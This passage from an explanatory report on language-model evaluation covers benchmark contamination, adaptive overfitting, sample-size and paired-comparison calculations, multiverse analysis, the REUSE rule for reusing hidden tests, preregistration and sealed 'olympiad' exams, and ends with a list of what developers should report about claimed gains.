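Haimes and colleagues then tested twenty models, some of which scored as much as 16 points lower on the new questions. Contamination probably explains part of this drop, because other researchers had already got GPT-4 and two other models to reproduce missing answer options from TruthfulQA. The two sets of questions had passed four checks that they matched, but for two of the three older models, the first check had a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, so the new questions could have been several points harder and still passed it.

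People wrote and revised every question without help from a language model, which made the work slow. Haimes and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers could instead withhold some of their items from the start. A random split gives them unpublished items that match the published ones, with almost no extra work.

For the second comparison, researchers have to change the task or how they judge it. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, did this for code in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. METR doesn't call this a basic limit on the agents' ability, since the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The result doesn't show overfitting either, because maintainers have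 higher standards than a test suite. Researchers could look for overfitting by comparing an earlier model with a later one. If the share of fixes that pass the tests rose by 15 points while the share that maintainers accept hardly moved, most of the gain would be in passing tests.

### How many items a comparison needs

Suppose a model scores 60% on a known benchmark and 57% on fresh items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size at the usual 5% significance level, each set needs

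*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43) / 0.03² ≈ 4,200 items

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that does this calculation.

With 500 items in each set, the smallest gap researchers could detect this reliably is 8.7 points. That is about twice the gain expected from luck when picking the best of 20 equally good versions, so researchers using a fresh copy of SWE-bench Verified could easily miss ordinary adaptive overfitting. Someone who only wants to know how good the model is needs fewer items and can ignore the old score. A thousand fresh items would measure the model's accuracy to within about 3 points.

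Researchers can reduce the number by testing two models on the same items. An item that is easy or hard for both then adds no noise to the comparison, and only the items on which their results differ count. If *d* is the share of such items, detecting a gap of δ between the models takes

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − δ²) / δ²

| Comparison of two models, 3-point gap | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Different items for each model | 4,200 for each |
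| Same items, results differ on 20% | 1,700 |
| Same items, results differ on 10% | 860 |

A single model's results on old and fresh items can't be paired like this because the items are different, but its results before and after training can be paired within each set. The calendar team's model rose from 40% to 55% on the known benchmark. Suppose the true gain on fresh bug reports were 12 points instead of 15, and the model's results before and after training differed on 20% of the tasks in each set. Detecting the 3-point shortfall would take about 3,200 tasks per set with pairing and about 8,500 without.

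In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller (2024) calculated that a paired comparison needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point gap, assuming that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and that their answers don't vary from run to run. When answers do vary, averaging several runs can reduce the smallest detectable gap. In Miller's example with 198 questions, it falls from 13.2 to 7.5 points with ten answers per question instead of one.

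Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the effects of pairing and averaging on real results. On HumanEval, which has 164 questions, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing or averaging alone reduced this to 8 points, and using both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

These calculations assume that items are independent. Miller found that accounting for groups of questions about the same passage raised the standard error on DROP, a reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small.

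### Rerunning the choices

A multiverse analysis tests whether a claimed gain depends on choices that could reasonably have been made differently. The researcher lists the defensible options for each choice, trains a model under every combination, and reports all the results.

Suppose the calendar team claims that raising the share of Python repairs in its data mix from 20% to 40% improves the model. It could also have chosen a different time limit, difficulty filter or grader. With two options for each, there are eight combinations, and the team trains one model with each mix under every combination, 16 in all. These invented results show how much the larger share adds, in points, on fresh bug reports:

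| Difficulty filter and grader | 30-minute limit | 60-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Four trial runs, selected tests | +6 | +1 |
| Four trial runs, all tests | +5 | 0 |
| Eight trial runs, selected tests | +5 | +1 |
| Eight trial runs, all tests | +4 | −2 |

A team that had tried only the first combination would report a 6-point gain. Across all eight, the gain averages 2.5 points and ranges from −2 to +6. The larger share adds about 5 points under the shorter limit and nothing under the longer one. This claim is narrower than the original but more useful. If repeated runs vary by about 1.1 points, as in Liang and colleagues' experiments, each entry has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Noise could then explain the differences within each column, but the difference between the columns is far too large.

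Psychologists developed multiverse analysis, and *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman et al., 2022) applied it to a dispute about training methods. Earlier researchers had reported that SGD with momentum, a standard rule for adjusting a network's weights, outperforms a popular alternative called Adam. Bell and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 at 96 combinations of the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and a minor setting of Adam's, and used a statistical model to estimate the results in between. SGD did better over a wide middle range of learning rates, and Adam did better outside it. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the performance gap, so either side could have supported its case by choosing a learning rate that favored it.

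The spread can be much wider when experiments are easy to run. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check. Other findings depend less on such choices. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reports a reanalysis of a text-classification study. The reanalysis varied the balance of the training data, the algorithm and the training settings, and mostly found effects in the original direction.

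Full multiverses take too much compute for a large model, because the number of training runs doubles with each extra two-way choice. Exploring with small models and checking only the main conclusions on a large one takes less. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) shows that agents can run many small experiments, with 10,469 in a single project. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes using this approach to develop a company's own language model. The developers varied one part of the data mix at a time on a model with 8 billion parameters, then checked at 32 billion whether each change still helped or hurt. They relied only on the direction of each effect, because results from the small model didn't always carry over.

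Those developers scored the confirmation runs only on BFCL, the function-calling benchmark they had also used to choose the mix. The results agree across model sizes, which makes luck an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out training on the test task, since that would raise the BFCL score at every size. A multiverse analysis can detect that effect only if it also scores the models on a different kind of task.

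The researcher also decides which options count as defensible and which runs to exclude. In a second study, Bell and colleagues excluded 115 of 224 runs from the analysis because they did not reach the required training accuracy.

### REUSE

Sun and colleagues proposed REUSE in September 2026 for systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that improve a score. It lets the developer, which may be a person or an AI agent, reuse one hidden test while limiting the risk of ever accepting a change that doesn't help. Each round works as follows:

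1. The developer proposes up to *K* new versions, using separate development data as freely as it likes.
2. The program runs the current version and each candidate on the same hidden items. It counts wins (items that only the candidate gets right) and losses (items that only the current version gets right).
3. It computes the probability of at least that many wins if every item on which the two differ were a coin toss. Statisticians call this a paired sign test.
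4. A candidate passes if the probability is below the round's limit. If several pass, the one with the largest measured gain replaces the current version.
5. The developer learns only which candidate the program promoted, if any. It sees no scores.

The limits come from an error budget. If α is the accepted risk of even one false promotion in the whole search, then in round *t*, after *p* promotions, each candidate gets

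δ = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^*p* × *K*]

There are C(*t* − 1, *p*) ways to choose the rounds in which promotions happened and *K*^*p* ways to choose the winners, so the number of possible histories is the product of the two. The other factors divide the budget among rounds, numbers of promotions, and the candidates within a round.

As in the proof for the Ladder algorithm, counting histories works because the hidden items can influence the developer only through past decisions. An ordinary sign test is valid for any single history, and REUSE divides the budget among all possible histories.

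Suppose the accepted risk is 5%, each round has eight candidates, and REUSE spends half of each δ on the sign test and the rest on a lower bound for the size of the improvement. If a candidate and the current version differ on 100 items, the candidate would need 59 wins to pass a single test at the 5% level. Under REUSE, it needs 67 in the first round. By round ten, after two promotions, there are 2,304 possible histories with that many promotions, and a candidate needs 80 wins.

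Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with other rules in their experiment on the program that classifies forest cover. The table gives the results for 30 runs with 2,000 hidden items. They measured the real gain on 50,000 other records and counted a promotion as false if it brought no gain on those records.

| Rule for accepting a change | Real gain | Promotions per run | False promotions, all runs |
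|---|---|---|---|
| Highest measured gain | 7.04 points | 13.0 | 75 |
| Elite, a search that keeps a pool of good versions | 6.72 points | 14.3 | 89 |
| A separate 5% test for each candidate | 6.45 points | 6.4 | 4 |
| The 5% divided equally among all comparisons | 2.35 points | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 points | 3.2 | 0 |

Elite had the highest share of false promotions, 20.7%, and REUSE had none. Dividing the risk equally also prevented false promotions, but at this test size it blocked most real improvements. REUSE probably did better because it uses much of its allowed risk early, when large improvements are still available. Its first-round limit is 25 times looser than the equal share. With 10,000 items, the difference between the two methods was small, 7.19 points against 6.90.

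The final program from REUSE was no better than the one from taking the highest score each round, but REUSE gives a developer confidence in each accepted change. That confidence matters most when a change has drawbacks the score doesn't measure, such as slower answers or more complicated code.

So far Sun and colleagues have tested REUSE only on this table of forest data. In post-training, with a test of 500 tasks, it would often miss small improvements. If versions differ on 10% of the tasks, the smallest improvement it can reliably detect is about 5 points in the first round and 9 points in round ten after two promotions. The guarantee also requires that the hidden items played no part in building the initial model or the development data, which is hard to ensure for a public benchmark. Like the other guarantees for reused tests, it covers only the population the items came from, so it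 doesn't address training on the test task.

A team that wants to see scores while it searches can test its finished candidates on separate items at the end. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called SIREN, which freezes a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly splits a separate pool of test items. It uses one part of each split to choose among the candidates and the other to score the choice, then averages the results. In the main experiments, the choice was a weighting that treated the candidates almost equally. If two candidates scored 65% and 60%, the better one would get a weight of only 51%, so the estimate is close to the shortlist's average. A team that plans to release only the winner would need a rule that gives the top candidate much more weight.

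### What other safeguards cost

| Safeguard | Main cost | Effect on luck with the questions | Effect on training on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations left unseen until the end | Restraint, and new tests for later models | Reveals it | Reveals it if the tasks differ in kind |
| Log of every evaluation consulted | Loss of secrecy | Lets outsiders estimate it | Shows which tests guided the training |
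| Choices registered in advance | Planning time and less flexibility | Prevents later selection | Little |
| Private test | Upkeep, and trust in the operator | Limits it if feedback is rare | Little if developers know the task type |
| Sealed exam | New tasks and central testing each time | Largely prevents it | Limits it if task types are secret too |

Holding evaluations back takes little extra work, and the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 teams have shown that it is practical. Keeping a log is also easy, because software can record each test automatically. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* comes with the settings, results and agent logs of all its experiments. Commercial developers have more to lose by publishing a log, since rivals could learn from it which data mixes failed. These developers could instead give the log to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

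Researchers who preregister an experiment publish a time-stamped plan beforehand, follow it as closely as they can and report any departures (*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, 2023). Work on language models has been slow to adopt the practice. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) cites workshops on it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2020 and 2021, but *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) reported that researchers in natural language processing rarely discussed it. That paper favours a version in which reviewers assess the plan before the experiment begins.

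Researchers using Vaccaro's preregistration template for behavioural experiments with AI agents specify exact model versions, complete prompts, compute limits, and rules for excluding answers. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Testing fifteen prompts before registering one is acceptable, but readers need to know about it. Vaccaro reports that preregistered studies in the social sciences tend to find smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if preregistration reduces selective reporting.

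A post-training team can't register every choice a year ahead, because it learns as it goes. It could register the last step: the rule for picking the checkpoint, the tests it will run once, and the settings. That would stop it from choosing the most flattering test afterwards. But as *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out, a registered plan covers only one set of choices, so it can't show whether other reasonable choices would have given the same result. Registration also doesn't stop a team from registering a plan to train on tasks that copy a benchmark's style.

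Private tests keep their items out of training data, but they too become less reliable with use. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes 120 "semi-private" puzzles used for an interim leaderboard. The organisers have never published these puzzles, but they have sent them to commercial models through the companies' online services, and they acknowledge that this carries some risk.

### A sealed exam

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose a stricter event modelled on school olympiads. Its organisers would

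1. publish the rules, including formats, time limits and scoring, but not the types of task
2. collect tasks through an open call, choose among them, and publish a digital fingerprint of the encrypted set so that nobody can alter it unnoticed
3. require each team to freeze its model before anyone outside the task committee sees a task
4. run every model with the same software and settings
5. publish the tasks, the scoring code and the results.

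Freezing the models prevents developers from fitting them to the test items, and keeping the task types secret makes it hard to prepare for a particular kind of task. Train-before-test corrects for unequal practice by giving every model the same preparation, whereas the olympiad tries to ensure that no model has any. A model in the olympiad could still do badly because an answer format is unfamiliar, so the two methods measure different things.

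One way to limit overfitting is to collect the test tasks only after entries have closed, as the organisers of the K Prize, a coding competition, announced they would do (Konwinski, 2024, *konwinski prize*). The first round drew 616 teams (Konwinski, 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*), and the winner solved 7.5% of the tasks (Digital Watch, *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*). That figure doesn't measure how inflated scores on the SWE-bench benchmark were, because the competition was aimed at smaller models. Entrants could still train for this kind of task, because they knew the test would use real issues from GitHub.

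Nobody has yet run the full olympiad. Cruz and Aji expect that it will be hard to recruit people to write good tasks for an unproven event, and they acknowledge that a handful of tasks may not represent a model's abilities. The 4,200-item calculation illustrates the second problem, since small differences between models would mean little with so few tasks. Companies that won't hand over their models could take part through an online service, but the organisers then couldn't be sure which system produced the answers.

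### When an unseen test stops being unseen

A held-back test is an independent check only until its result influences a later model. If a team's new model does badly on a held-back coding test, the team will look for better coding data, and the test will then have influenced the next model. Ignoring the result would keep the test independent, but it would waste the most useful information the test produced.

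Using a held-back test occasionally does limited damage through luck. Suppose a team checks five finished, equally good models on a test of 500 questions and builds on the best. With independent errors and 60% accuracy, luck adds about 2.5 points to that model's score, compared with 6.2 points for the best of 256. But a team that looks at the questions even once learns what kind of task the test contains, and can then commission thousands of similar tasks. Fresh questions of the same kind won't restore the test after that. The team should treat it as a development evaluation from then on and hold back a different kind of task for the next model.

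### What a developer should report

Evaluation settings alone can change the apparent result. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) examines how reasoning scores depend on details such as the version of the dataset and whether the instructions come before or after the question. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) shows that different evaluation choices can give the same model very different fairness scores. For comparisons of coding agents, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reporting the average difference per item with its uncertainty, because equal averages can hide a few large reversals. To judge a claimed gain, an outsider would need to know:

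- the score of the starting model, tested with a suitable prompt and the same tools and budget as the final one
- which evaluations the developer consulted during development, how often, and which it held back
- how many versions it compared, and how it chose the one it released
- which training tasks it based on a benchmark or designed to resemble one
- the gain on fresh items of the same kind, and on a different kind of task that needs the same skill
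- the number of items and runs behind each result, with the paired difference and its standard error
- the evaluation settings, and any tests on which the model got worse
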